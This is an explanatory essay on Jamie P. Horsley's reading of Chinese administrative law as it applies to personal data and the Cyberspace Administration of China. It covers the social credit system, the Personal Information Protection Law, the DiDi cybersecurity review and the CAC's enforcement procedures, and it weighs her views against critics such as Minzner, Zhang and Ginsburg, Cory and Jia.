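# Jamie P. Horsley on reading Chinese data and AI regulation through administrative law

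## What does Jamie Horsley argue about Chinese law?

Jamie P. Horsley is an American lawyer who writes about Chinese administrative law, which governs how government bodies make rules, grant licences, punish and answer for their acts. It covers the ministries and local departments that regulate food safety, finance and pollution, and in recent years the state has applied the same tools to personal data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. The Chinese Communist Party leads every body that writes or applies these rules, so outsiders often doubt that they are really law. Horsley asks what a lawyer would ask about any regulator: what legal basis it has, what procedures it must follow and who can challenge it. She argues that ordinary officials work under legal duties that have some real effect, but that the Party keeps certain cases and institutions beyond those duties.

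According to Brookings' profile *Jamie P. Horsley*, she moved to Beijing in 1981 for the law firm Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, to help companies enter China's newly opened market. She later served as a US commercial attaché in Beijing and Manila and ran Motorola's government relations for China. In 2002 she joined Yale Law School's China Law Center, now the Paul Tsai China Center, and led it for more than a decade. She has been a fellow of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2016. Most of her work concerns government transparency and public participation in official decisions.

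### How Chinese norms rank

The legal force of a Chinese official document depends on who issued it and by what procedure. Horsley explained this hierarchy in *A primer on how Chinese law might enforce a US-China trade deal*, written for Brookings in May 2019. At the time, American negotiators wanted Beijing to put its trade promises into law, and Beijing was reportedly offering regulations instead.

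| Norm | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Highest after the constitution |
| State Council regulation | The State Council (the cabinet) | Binding nationwide, but may not conflict with a law |
| Departmental rule | A central government agency | Binding, but ranks below laws and State Council regulations |
| Regulatory document | Government bodies at any level, as opinions, notices or circulars | Guides policy, but is not itself enforceable law |
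| Intraparty regulation | The Party, sometimes jointly with the State Council | Made under the Party's own procedures, outside state legislation |

A State Council regulation can fill a gap where no law exists, but it cannot deal with crimes or with penalties that restrict personal freedom. Horsley considered such regulations an acceptable second choice for meeting some of the American demands, because drafts go out for comment and Chinese courts enforce the final text.

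Much of the abuse happens through regulatory documents. In *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Horsley cited a conservative estimate that they number in the millions. Government offices had used them to impose fees and demand certificates, and one notorious kind forbade employees to take a holiday. A State Council circular of May 2018 tried to control them. A significant document must now go through an assessment of need and feasibility, public consultation, a legality review and a collective decision, and an agency must publish it before enforcing it.

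Intraparty regulations are outside this hierarchy. Horsley (2019), in *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era*, points out that regulations the Party issues jointly with the State Council count as intraparty regulations, so the comment and disclosure rules for state legislation do not apply to them. Joint regulations used to deal mainly with managing officials, but by 2019 they also covered environmental protection and statistical fraud. By then, some government rules also cited a Party policy paper, instead of a law, as their direct basis.

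### What an agency owes the public

An administrative organ is a state body subject to administrative law, under which people can normally sue it. Several statutes set its duties.

A Chinese agency needs legal authority for what it does. Since a 2015 amendment, the Legislation Law has barred departmental rules from reducing people's rights or adding to their obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. A 2018 circular applied the same principle to regulatory documents, which rank below departmental rules. An agency may not use them to create a licence, a penalty or a market-entry condition unless higher legislation allows it.

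Before making a rule final, the agency must normally publish the draft and take public comments, a procedure called notice and comment. This requirement also comes from the Legislation Law, and State Council procedures add the details. For State Council regulations, the usual comment period is at least 30 days, unless the State Council decides not to consult, according to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025). A revision of those procedures took effect on 1 July 2026. Under it, drafters are to seek views from citizens, companies and trade associations, as Zhang (2026) reported in the *People's Daily*. The revision also writes Party leadership into the procedures and adds a fast track for regulations that are urgent, narrow and free of major disagreement. Comments sometimes matter. In 2017, the Cyberspace Administration of China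 (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and AI services, published a draft on cross-border data transfers, then shelved it after strong foreign objections, according to the Brookings primer.

The Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 bars ministries from creating permits by departmental rule. Their rules can only specify how to implement permits that higher legislation has created. The Administrative Penalty Law, first passed in 1996 and revised in 2021, requires an agency to state the facts, reasons and legal basis before it punishes anyone and to listen to their defence. For heavy penalties, such as a large fine or the loss of a licence, the person can demand a hearing.

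Disclosure has a weaker legal basis. The Open Government Information (OGI) Regulations require agencies to publish records and answer requests for them, but these are State Council regulations, which rank below any law the legislature passes.

Someone who objects to an official decision has two main remedies: an appeal decided within the administration, under the Administrative Reconsideration Law, and a lawsuit against the government body, under the Administrative Litigation Law. Chinese courts cannot strike down a State Council regulation or a departmental rule. They can examine a regulatory document, but only when a plaintiff is already suing over an act based on it. The Regulatory Review article gives the Supreme People's Court's 2018 list of grounds for finding such a document unlawful: the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required procedure, contradicted higher legislation,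 or added to the public's obligations without a legal basis.

### The argument

Horsley's 2019 Brookings paper is the closest she has come to setting out these views as a formal argument. Five of its claims together form a single argument.

Horsley's argument starts from how routine much of Chinese governance is. What she calls the "normal" legal system handles most commercial, civil, criminal and administrative cases, such as contract disputes, burglary trials and quarrels over permits. She considers this system to be maturing in both substance and procedure.

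Horsley argues that the Chinese Communist Party, though it can ignore the law, uses it because law makes Party rule more legitimate and more effective. A complex economy needs officials who settle everyday matters professionally. Her main evidence is the constitutional amendment of March 2018, when the Party under General Secretary Xi Jinping wrote its own leadership into Article 1. From 1982 until then, the main text of the constitution had not mentioned the Party. The amendment suggests to Horsley that Xi sees value in legal form.

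If both claims hold, procedure should constrain ordinary officials, which is what matters most to anyone reading a Chinese regulation. Horsley notes that three recent sets of State Council procedures, on regulations, rules and major decisions, spelled out the Party's role but also required more expert input, more openness and 30-day comment periods. The Party's charter lets Party organisations inside state bodies assist and supervise the chief administrator but not direct the professional work. She suggests that Party leadership over rulemaking might resemble the White House budget office's review of major American regulations, which checks that they are consistent with political priorities. She hedges the comparison with good reason, since an American company can challenge the resulting rule in an independent court.

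Horsley describes China as a dual state, in which law governs most matters but the authorities act outside it against people the Party sees as threats. She traces the idea to Mao Zedong's 1957 distinction between conflicts among the people and conflicts with the enemy, which a Party directive repeated in January 2019. No published standard defines when a person becomes a threat, and no independent body seems to review the decision. Her examples include corruption suspects, whom investigators can detain without access to a lawyer or a court, and the detention of more than a million people in Xinjiang under regulations that give no legal basis for it.

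Horsley's last claim concerns several merged party-state bodies that a 2018 reorganisation created or enlarged. Each is a single institution with both a Party name and a state name. One is the National Supervision Commission, which investigates corruption and shares its organisation with the Party's discipline commission. Another is the CAC, which is also the office of a Party commission. Horsley writes in one passage that the mergers remove these bodies from the reach of state law, and in another passage of the same paper that they are only "potentially" outside it. The weaker wording is safer to rely on because the CAC also issues rules in its state capacity.

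A second reorganisation in 2023 tested this claim. In The Diplomat's *What Is the State of the Chinese State?* (2023), Horsley counted one state agency that moved directly under the Party, the office for Hong Kong and Macao affairs, although some analysts had expected the Party to absorb large parts of the government. The science ministry became the working office of a new Party commission but remained a ministry, and the new National Data Bureau went to the state side, under the economic planning agency. Horsley concluded that the public was still entitled to disclosure and consultation by administrative organs and a chance to sue them, even when these rights were "imperfectly implemented". The count supports her on structure but is weaker evidence of how agencies behave, because an agency can remain part of the government while the Party body above it makes the decisions.

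### Is this only rule by law?

The standard objection is that China has rule by law, in which law is the Party's instrument and doesn't restrain anyone the Party wants left free. Carl Minzner of Fordham Law School gives the historical case for this view. His *Legal Reform in the Xi Jinping Era* describes a "turn against law" from around 2005, when the authorities pushed judges towards mediation, revived Maoist ideals of the populist judge and grew less tolerant of public interest lawyers. This reversed reforms the Party had launched in the 1980s and 1990s. The Party took up legal reform again in 2014, but on a top-down model that Minzner likens to the Party's disciplinary system and to the imperial censorate, whose officials policed other officials. Ruiping Ye, writing for the U.S.-Asia Law Institute (USALI) at New York University, argues that the Patriotic Education Law shows that governing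 "according to the law" can mean giving policy documents the status of statutes.

Horsley grants much of this. She writes in her Brookings primer that the Party may overturn or ignore legislation "when politically expedient", and she concedes in *Revitalizing Law and Governance Collaboration with China* (2020) that the party-state at times ignores its own laws and uses law as a means of repression. Everyone in this debate accepts that the Party deals with its enemies outside the law, but Minzner disagrees with Horsley about what sustains the system. In a 2016 discussion transcribed by ChinaFile, he argued that Xi was ruling increasingly through fear, ideology and personal charisma, and was breaking the institutional habits of the reform era. His list of warning signs included talk of loosening term and age limits so that Xi could stay on, and the legislature removed the limit on presidential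 terms two years later.

Taisu Zhang of Yale and Tom Ginsburg of the University of Chicago read the same event the other way. In their 2019 article *China's Turn Toward Law*, they argue that Xi would hardly have accepted the political damage of amending the constitution unless it already carried authority. Both readings fit the facts. The amendment shows that the leadership cares about constitutional form, but it is no evidence that the constitution ever stopped the leadership from doing something it wanted.

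Their stronger argument is about controlling local officials. Beijing cannot watch every county government, so it can either let localities run themselves, as it largely did in the 1980s and 1990s, or hold local officials to written rules and strengthen the courts that apply them. Xi has rejected local autonomy, so he needs the rules. This explains why a party that wants legitimacy would go as far as restraining its own administrators, which Horsley's argument does not. It also weakens the rule-by-law objection, because law used to control officials does constrain them, even if it doesn't constrain the leaders who use it.

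Zhang and Ginsburg disagree with Horsley about merged bodies. They see the National Supervision Commission as a step towards legality, because the constitution and a statute now govern investigative powers that the Party used to hold alone. Horsley thinks the commission's actions, though nominally the state's, may now fall outside the law. The two sides use different standards. Zhang and Ginsburg define legalism as a willingness to follow the written law and to strengthen the bodies that enforce it. An agency can meet that standard even if its statute gives the people it targets no access to a lawyer or a judge. Horsley's standard includes whether anyone can challenge the agency, which makes it more useful to someone subject to a regulator's decision.

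The boundary of the dual state is a difficulty for Horsley's position, which depends a good deal on the category of threats staying small enough that most matters are "normal". *China's Age of Counterreform*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes that category growing to include public interest lawyers in the early 2000s, social media, civil society and academia by the 2010s, and consulting firms in an anti-espionage crackdown in 2023. Such growth is easy to explain since, as Horsley observes, nobody publishes a standard for who counts as an enemy.

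The best numbers on ordinary officials come from the courts. At the ChinaFile event, the legal scholar Neysun Mahboubi reported that administrative lawsuits had risen from about 150,000 to about 250,000 in a year, after a revision of the Administrative Litigation Law and directives telling courts to accept more cases. In *The Rise of the Chinese Judiciary and Its Limits*, Zhang and Liu (2025) analysed more than 1.6 million judicial documents. They found that courts accepted 79 per cent more administrative cases from 2014 to 2020, and concluded that the judiciary has become a more significant check on government. This supports Horsley, although much of the early rise followed instructions from above.

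The leadership has since promoted administrative reconsideration over lawsuits, as Luo (2025) shows in *Internalizing Public Disputes*, and the revised Administrative Reconsideration Law of 2023 formalised this preference. New implementing regulations took effect in July 2026, and a guide for officials, Fujian Department of Finance's *《中华人民共和国行政复议法实施条例》解读* (2026), calls reconsideration the "main channel" for such disputes. Citizens still have a legal remedy, but by the party-state's choice, the government itself now judges more of their complaints.

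Horsley's most recent work challenges the claim about ordinary officials more strongly than most of her critics do. In 2025 she examined the Private Economy Promotion Law, which was meant to reassure private companies. Few areas of Chinese governance are less politically sensitive, since the Party wants these firms to invest and hire. In Brookings' *Will China's private economy promotion law reassure its private sector?* (2025), she found that the first draft mostly restated duties that officials already had and had failed to keep, while Chinese commentators asked for concrete ways to enforce them. The legislature customarily publishes a second draft for comment, but did not do so for this law. In *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, Horsley (2025) judged that the final text, in force since 20 May 2025, still did too little to make the government comply.

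Beijing has responded by supervising its officials more closely. Li (2025), in *China crafts new rules to curb excessive enforcement, justice minister says*, reported that inspections of businesses fell by more than 30 per cent in the first eight months of 2025. State Council regulations on supervising administrative enforcement followed in February 2026. Officials seem to respond to pressure from the central government. It is much less certain that they respond when a company cites the statute, and Horsley's latest findings on that are discouraging.

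## Does Chinese law limit how the state uses personal data?

Chinese agencies keep records on private citizens and companies, including fines, court judgments and health data. Horsley discusses the legal limits on those records mainly in two articles, one on social credit and one on privacy law.

### Social credit

In October 2018 the American vice president, Mike Pence, called China's social credit system "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Horsley replied in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, written for Foreign Policy that year, that no such system existed. The actual system grew out of a 2014 State Council plan and aims to reduce fraud and counterfeiting. Agencies record who has broken regulations or ignored court judgments, share those records and publish some of them. They blacklist serious offenders, and other agencies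 then add their own restrictions. *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), by Jeremy Daum, a colleague of Horsley's at Yale, gives the example of a company that sells tainted food and may later have trouble getting permission to trade securities. Daum reached much the same view of the system as Horsley.

Horsley corrected three common beliefs about China's social credit system. China had no national score. A few dozen towns computed scores, mainly to decide who got rewards, as did private loyalty programmes such as Ant Financial's Sesame Credit, which outsiders often mistook for a forerunner of a government scheme. The system also did not hold data on every citizen. Someone who had never run a company, borrowed money, broken the law or defaulted on a judgment was unlikely to appear in it. The official blacklists relied on published standards of legal compliance, so people were not punished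 for their shopping habits, social behaviour or political loyalty.

Later research mostly supports this. Vincent Brussee, in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* (2021), reported that about 75 per cent of those the system targeted nationally were on blacklists for ignoring court orders. Horsley described the rules accurately, but some local officials did not follow them. One city blacklisted a resident over online comments about a local COVID-19 outbreak, and a county in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who protested against Mandarin-language teaching.

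She also found faults in the rules and the way agencies applied them. The standards for blacklisting were not always clear, and agencies did not always notify the people they listed or let them object. A blacklist could therefore work much like a penalty, but without the safeguards of the Administrative Penalty Law. Some restrictions also lasted longer than the debts that led to them. When his bank refused him a credit card, one man learned that it did not know he was off the blacklist.

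Horsley wrote that the authorities were not scoring every citizen, "at least not yet". She did not rule out a future score that used opaque algorithms for political ends, and noted that offences such as spreading online rumours could already lead to social credit penalties.

In a later interview, U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Jamie Horsley on Data Privacy and China's Social Credit System*, she still saw no citizen score. She said the system had gradually been "legalized", with rights to correct wrong entries and time limits on listings, but could still help enforce punishments for speech. A draft national social credit law went out for comment in November 2022, but in March 2025 the general offices of the Party and the State Council were still guiding the system through joint opinions.

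### The draft privacy law

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021 is China's first general privacy statute, and it covers both companies and state bodies. In *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (DigiChina, January 2021), Horsley examined a draft of the law. The draft applied to every "state organ", a category that includes legislatures, courts, prosecutors and military commissions as well as administrative organs.

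Under the draft, a state organ could handle personal information only within its legal powers and as far as its statutory duties required. It had to notify people and obtain their consent. It could not publish their data or give it to anyone else, even another state organ, unless those people agreed or a law or State Council regulation allowed it.

The exceptions removed much of this protection. An agency could use data without consent if it needed the data for its statutory duties, an emergency or certain other purposes in the public interest. It did not have to give notice or get consent if legislation required secrecy or if doing so would impede its work. Horsley presumed that this covered national security and law enforcement.

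The draft and existing law offered several remedies, each with a weakness:

- **Access, correction and deletion.** People could ask to see their data and have errors corrected or illegally collected data deleted. The OGI Regulations already gave similar rights, but only against administrative organs.
- **Complaints.** A superior body could order an organ to correct a violation and could discipline its staff, but this left the government to police itself.
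- **Compensation.** The draft set out no procedure for claims. The Supreme People's Court had just added privacy disputes to its official list of civil cases but not to its list of administrative ones, which left it unclear whether courts would hear such claims against agencies.
- **Prosecution.** Officials who sold or leaked data could face criminal charges, and some police officers had. Prosecutors could also sue in the public interest over large-scale violations. Victims could not require them to do either.

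Horsley doubted that an individual had any formal remedy against a court or a legislature. Chinese courts cannot hear administrative suits about national defence or foreign policy, and they are reluctant to judge national security matters. Even ordinary challenges to official acts seldom succeed.

Horsley concluded that applying the law to all state organs was "largely aspirational" for the time being. She still saw value in it, because China was building a legal framework and could later add enforceable limits on administrative organs, and perhaps on others. She urged the legislature to include in the final text explicit legal tools that citizens could use against the state.

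### What the final law changed

The legislature took only part of that advice. The table compares the October 2020 draft, translated into English by Creemers, Shi and Dudley (2020), in *Translation*, with the final text in China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021).

| Subject | Draft of October 2020 | Law in force since November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent | State organs must give notice and obtain consent, with exceptions | State organs must give notice, with exceptions; the specific duty to obtain consent is gone |
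| Publishing and sharing | State organs may do neither without consent or legal authority | No specific ban on state organs; the general rules for all data handlers apply |
| Access to one's own data | An organ may refuse where legislation requires secrecy or exempts it from giving notice | An organ may also refuse where notice would hinder its duties |
| Refused requests | The data handler must give reasons | The data handler must give reasons, and the person may sue |

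The most important loss is probably the ban on publishing and sharing personal data. The general rules still require a person's separate consent before anyone discloses their data or passes it on, but the final law waives consent when the processing is necessary for a statutory duty. An agency that publishes a list of names can therefore cite its duties, and the dispute is then about whether publication was necessary. Citizens gain a new right to sue, but it applies to data handlers in general, and the law sets out no separate procedure for claims against an agency.

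One gap Horsley identified was that policy, not law, governed data sharing between agencies in 2021. The State Council closed it with regulations issued in June 2025, which took effect on 1 August. Each department must list its data and mark every entry as shareable, shareable with conditions or not shareable, according to Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025). A department that refuses another's request must give written reasons. Agencies overseeing the sharing must also protect personal information and carry out security assessments, according to MLex's *China enacts regulations to boost government data sharing, effective Aug. 1* (2025).

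These regulations, though, are mainly meant to make agencies share more data. A department may not collect data again if shared data will meet its needs, according to Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025). This saves people from supplying the same details twice, but it also lets an agency obtain their data without contacting them. China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System* warns that a working national system would give the Party a powerful tool of control. The PIPL allows processing wherever a State Council regulation provides for it, so the new regulations may make sharing harder to challenge.

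### Cases against state bodies

Most of the known cases against state bodies come from procuratorates, the public prosecutors' offices. Mark Jia's *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024) describes one from Jiangxi province that predates the PIPL. A county agricultural bureau had published a list of machinery subsidies online, with the identity numbers, addresses, bank accounts and phone numbers of more than a thousand farmers. The procuratorate formally suggested that the bureau correct this, and the bureau removed the material. Prosecutors in Zhenjiang took up a similar case against a government body that had left personal details in documents on its disclosure page.

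China's top prosecutors included the Jiangxi case in a set of model cases, and every agency in that set complied. Prosecutors choose model cases partly to advertise their successes, so the set is weak evidence of how agencies usually respond. Chinese state media reported that public-interest filings over personal information rose from 147 in 2019 to 5,188 in the first three quarters of 2022, but that total is not limited to cases against state bodies.

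Lawsuits by individuals are much harder to find. In August 2023 Jia searched the national database of court decisions for mentions of the PIPL and found 165 entries, only one of which was an administrative case. The database is incomplete, so the true number may be higher. Some courts also rejected privacy claims that conflicted with state interests. A court in Shandong refused to make a pharmacy delete a customer's data because local pandemic rules did not allow the deletion. The Beijing High People's Court sided with a residents' committee, reasoning that the Civil Code imposes no liability for processing data to protect the public interest.

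The clearest restraint on the police came from the Legislative Affairs Commission, a staff body of the national legislature that checks lower-level legislation. Regulations in Gansu and Inner Mongolia had let traffic police search drivers' phone records after an accident. In 2019 the commission reportedly found that these rules had no legal basis and violated the freedom and privacy of correspondence, which China's constitution protects. The regional legislatures then removed them.

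### How a citizen would contest a disclosure

Suppose one of the Jiangxi farmers had challenged the subsidy list alone, under current law. The farmer would first ask the bureau to delete the bank details. The bureau may have a duty to publish who received subsidies, but it would struggle to show that this duty required publishing account numbers. The OGI Regulations also bar agencies from releasing private information without consent, unless the public interest justifies it.

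If the bureau refused, it would have to give reasons. The farmer could then complain to a department responsible for data protection, which must report back on the outcome and can order the bureau to correct the violation. The farmer could also apply for administrative reconsideration or sue. A court could examine whether the bureau had authority to publish the list, whether the details were necessary and whether the public-interest exception applied. If the farmer had suffered a loss, he or she could claim compensation, and the PIPL requires a data handler to prove that it was not at fault.

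Suppose instead that the police had passed the farmer's data to another agency and cited national security. The police need not give notice if it would hinder their duties, so the farmer might never learn of the transfer. If the farmer suspected it and asked to see the data, the police could refuse on the same ground. The PIPL allows a lawsuit over the refusal, but a court reluctant to judge national security matters is unlikely to examine the claim. The farmer could then complain only to the data protection authorities or a higher police office, neither of which is independent. In Horsley's terms, the case would fall outside the normal legal system, on the other side of the dual state.

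### Does the law bind only companies?

Nigel Cory, a trade policy specialist, takes a harsher view of Chinese data law as a whole. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argued that its obligations "run one way". Companies must classify and protect their data, store it in China and seek approval to move it abroad, while the state "faces no equivalent constraint". No independent court can review the state's access to data, and no rule requires the state to reveal when it does so. Cory regards this imbalance as the purpose of the system.

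One of Cory's main examples is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. He acknowledges that Daum doubts whether the relevant article was meant to compel people to gather information, but replies that the duty's exact limits matter little when no independent court can enforce them.

The PIPL requires state bodies to stay within their powers, collect only what they need and normally give notice, so Cory is wrong that they face no comparable duties. But a company that seriously violates the PIPL can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, while a state organ faces an order to correct the violation and discipline for the officials responsible. Cory's argument is strongest on access by the police and intelligence services, where exceptions to the notice requirement make violations hard to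 discover.

Horsley already conceded much of this in her 2021 article, where she wrote that the draft would leave state organs with broad authority to obtain and use personal information, and that its duties would be hard to enforce against them. She does not concede that ordinary agencies are free of legal limits, and Cory's evidence about intelligence access has little bearing on agencies such as a county agricultural bureau.

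Jia asks why a state that watches its citizens so closely would pass a privacy law. Jia's main answer is legitimacy. Data leaks and scandals had angered the public, and privacy law let the central leadership present itself as protecting citizens from criminals, companies and careless local governments. It also drew attention away from the leadership's own surveillance. Economic growth is not a sufficient explanation, because China's online retail market had overtaken America's by 2013, before China had most of its data protection rules. The cases against state bodies fit the legitimacy explanation well, since prosecutors corrected local offices for publishing personal details by mistake and did not challenge surveillance.

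Horsley largely accepts the point about legitimacy. In 2021 she attributed the draft's checks on government to "the expectations of the Chinese people". In the later interview she said the Party needs to keep its legitimacy and understands how much people care about privacy. Her example was the health codes that tracked people during the pandemic. Some local governments tried to make them permanent but dropped the plans when the public objected.

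Jia and Horsley differ more over what privacy law may become. Jia warns that the law could help sustain surveillance by making people more willing to accept it, while Horsley sees it as a basis for further limits on the state. Public anger can produce such limits, as the end of the health codes and the phone searches shows, but no citizen's lawsuit ended either practice.

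## Is China's internet regulator bound by administrative law?

The PIPL puts the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in charge of coordinating and supervising data protection. An ordinary ministry with such powers would have to follow the administrative statutes, and a company it fined could sue it. The CAC is also a Party office, which makes it the hardest test of Horsley's view that law constrains ordinary regulators. She examined its legal status in *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a study for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. She found that the CAC often acts like an administrative organ but may not legally be one.

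### From propaganda office to regulator

The CAC began as the State Internet Information Office, which the State Council's general office set up in May 2011 to clean up online content. It was part of the State Council Information Office, which was the state name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. According to Sinopsis' *Xi’s centralisation of external propaganda*, the internet office at first existed only in name but soon had full-time staff.

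In February 2014 the regulator became the office of a new Party leading group on cybersecurity, which Xi Jinping chaired. That August the State Council authorised it to manage online content and enforce the rules. Its official English name became the Cyberspace Administration of China, though its Chinese name stayed the same.

In March 2018 the Party turned the leading group into a commission. A State Council notice then described the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and listed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. Horsley reads this as formal confirmation that the CAC is outside the State Council's system. Its position seems unchanged, since Acharya (2026) still describes it as both a Party organ and a state regulator.

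Meanwhile, the legislature kept adding to the CAC's powers. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 made it responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work across the government, including security reviews and checks on data leaving the country. The Data Security Law of 2021 added the coordination of online data security, and the PIPL added the coordination of personal information protection. Horsley noticed that these laws refer to the CAC and "State Council departments". If the CAC were one of those departments, one would expect the laws to say "other State Council departments".

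### How far it behaves like an agency

The CAC acts most like an ordinary regulator when it makes rules. It calls them departmental rules, and it usually cites a legal basis and publishes drafts for 30 days of comment, though Horsley found some shorter periods. On 22 November 2025, for example, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security published a draft on personal data held by large online platforms. They cited three laws and a State Council regulation in their notice and accepted comments until 22 December.

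The scope and legal status of the CAC's rules are uncertain. Horsley questioned how far the CAC may make rules alone outside online content and cross-border data. The PIPL also refers to the CAC's "provisions", where the usual statutory term is "departmental rules". If the terms differ in meaning, CAC provisions might be regulatory documents, intraparty regulations or a new kind of legislation. The distinction matters to companies because these differ in legal force.

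The CAC had published the requirements for press cards and online news permits, and some lists of companies with permits. It had not issued the general rules that most regulators adopt on how licence applicants can be heard or appeal.

The CAC's record on disclosure was much worse. In 2022 it published no annual report under the OGI Regulations and offered no channel for requesting information. It also withheld its budget, its internal structure and the document that defines its duties and staffing. The CAC is a merged party-state body, but that does not fully explain the lack of disclosure. The state secrets administration has the same dual status and publishes disclosure reports, and at least one local cyberspace office publishes them too.

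Local offices can also be more open about their powers. Yinchuan's internet information office, in north-western China, publishes a list of the penalties it can impose, with the legal basis and the steps its officials must follow. In serious cases, for example, it can fine a news site 20,000 to 30,000 yuan for carrying banned content.

### The DiDi case

The CAC's best-known case began when the ride-hailing company DiDi raised US$4.4 billion by listing its shares in New York at the end of June 2021. The law at the time did not require Chinese approval for the listing. But the CAC had asked DiDi to wait for a cybersecurity review, and listing anyway may have angered the regulator.

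Two days after the listing, on 2 July, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review and stopped DiDi from registering new users. The rules then in force provided for a review when a company bought or installed products or services that might endanger cybersecurity. Selling shares abroad did not seem to fit that description, so the review had no clear legal basis. Horsley found the CAC's authority equally unclear when it halted registrations and when it then ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps for illegally collecting personal information.

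On 10 July the CAC proposed changing the rules so that certain companies holding personal information on more than a million people would need a review before listing abroad. Publishing a draft was the proper procedure, but this draft would create the authority for a kind of review that the CAC had already begun. Horsley also objected that the CAC issued the draft and approved the final version alone, although the Cybersecurity Law called for regulators to act jointly.

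The CAC's review then lasted more than a year, longer than either version of the rules allowed. The original rules set a general limit of 45 days, or up to three and a half months in contested cases, and the revised rules allowed five months.

In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi US$1.2 billion for violating the cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws. This step had the firmest legal basis, since all three laws provide for fines. An unnamed CAC official listed many violations in a published Q&A, but the CAC withheld the decision itself on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot check which provision supports the fine. The most likely basis for such a large sum is the turnover-based fine in the PIPL, which took effect four months after the review began.

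The CAC made a public announcement about DiDi, but it published nothing when it apparently finished reviewing two other companies that it had investigated soon after DiDi. Those companies announced that they had corrected security problems but did not say what the problems were.

Horsley suspected that politics mattered more than data security in the DiDi case. The length of the review and the secrecy of the decision support her suspicion, but neither proves it. She also noted that Party policy had just called for closer scrutiny of cross-border data, so the CAC was following a Party instruction even where its legal authority was doubtful. This is awkward for her wider argument, because DiDi was a commercial company in a dispute with its regulator, and she expects the "normal" legal system to handle such disputes.

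### The enforcement procedures

Few companies deal directly with the central CAC, as DiDi did. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, told Kuo in *In a League of Its Own* that local offices carry out the vast majority of enforcement and vary in competence, while the central CAC decides the most important cases.

Written procedures govern how these offices punish companies. The first version, translated in DigiChina's *Regulations for Internet Content Management Administration Law Enforcement Procedures* (2017), covered only online content. In September 2022 the CAC published a draft that also covered cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The CAC had just created a separate enforcement bureau, and the law firm Linklaters noted that many observers had thought the agency lacked the staff to enforce its own rules.

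Horsley translated the draft *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022) for DigiChina and analysed it in a DigiChina article that November. The draft gave cyberspace departments a new power to seal or seize property in privacy cases. It also added protections, mostly copied from the 2021 revision of the Administrative Penalty Law. Officials had to show their credentials unprompted, could not use illegally obtained evidence and could not fine a company twice for the same violation. A company could escape punishment if it quickly corrected a minor first offence or proved that it was not at fault.

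The draft extended the right to a hearing to more kinds of penalty, including orders to close a business, and required officials to base their decision on the hearing record. In major or difficult cases, qualified staff had to check that the penalty was lawful. The draft also set a 90-day deadline for decisions and required a record of the whole process.

Horsley found six parts of the Administrative Penalty Law missing from the draft:

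- The official who chairs a hearing may not have investigated the case, and those who decide a fine may not collect it.
- An agency normally has two years to punish a violation, or five in certain serious cases involving life, health or financial security.
- Agencies must publicise who can impose penalties, on what grounds and how to seek a remedy.
- A company may refuse an inspection if the officers do not produce valid credentials.
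- Agencies must publish penalty decisions that have a certain social impact.
- People can claim compensation for harm that officials cause during enforcement.

The second omission is partial. Article 18 of the draft does not state a time limit, but it lets an office open a case only within the statutory period for imposing penalties.

The CAC adopted the final procedures in February 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, and they took effect on 1 June. The table compares them with the draft, using the summaries in WilmerHale's *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* and China Justice Observer's *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement* (2023).

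| Subject | Draft of September 2022 | Final procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a penalty | Required; without it, the office may not impose the penalty | Same |
| Hearing | On request, before heavy penalties | Same |
| Legal review | Required in major or difficult cases | Same |
| Deadline | 90 days, plus 60 in complex cases | Same |
| Further delay | The office's own leaders decide | The next higher office or the CAC decides |
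| National security | No special rule | City and lower offices must report such cases to the office above |
| Admitted violations | No special rule | Faster decision if the company accepts the facts and the penalty |
| Reconsideration and lawsuits | The company may seek either | Same |

The new rule on delays helps companies because a local office can no longer keep extending its own deadline, but it would not have helped DiDi, whose case the CAC handled itself. WilmerHale's summary mentions none of the six protections that Horsley says are missing. The summary may be incomplete, but it covers the text almost article by article and includes much smaller changes.

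If the CAC is an administrative organ, the Administrative Penalty Law binds it directly and fills all the gaps. Horsley thinks it is not, in which case the CAC seems free to choose which of the law's requirements to accept.

### What the CAC publishes about its penalties

The duty to publish important decisions is the easiest of the six to check. In September 2025 the CAC announced a penalty against ByteDance's news app Toutiao. Jiang (2025) reported in *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'* that the Beijing office acted under the CAC's guidance. The CAC named the app and said the penalty was for promoting harmful items on its main trending list.

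A year later, on 15 September 2026, the CAC described ten enforcement cases in some detail in a notice that Xinhua republished. A property company in Chongqing used more than ten cameras to collect over 5,000 records of customers' faces without their separate consent. A hospital in Henan still had 700 security flaws after the local office ordered it to fix its systems. Two of the ten cases involved AI services.

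The legal reasoning is much thinner. Each entry names the laws the company broke but not the articles. Six of the ten cases ended in fines, but the notice does not give the amounts. It also leaves out the companies' names and does not mention any defence, hearing or appeal. A compliance officer could learn what the CAC objects to, but not whether a penalty was proportionate or why one company got a warning and another a fine.

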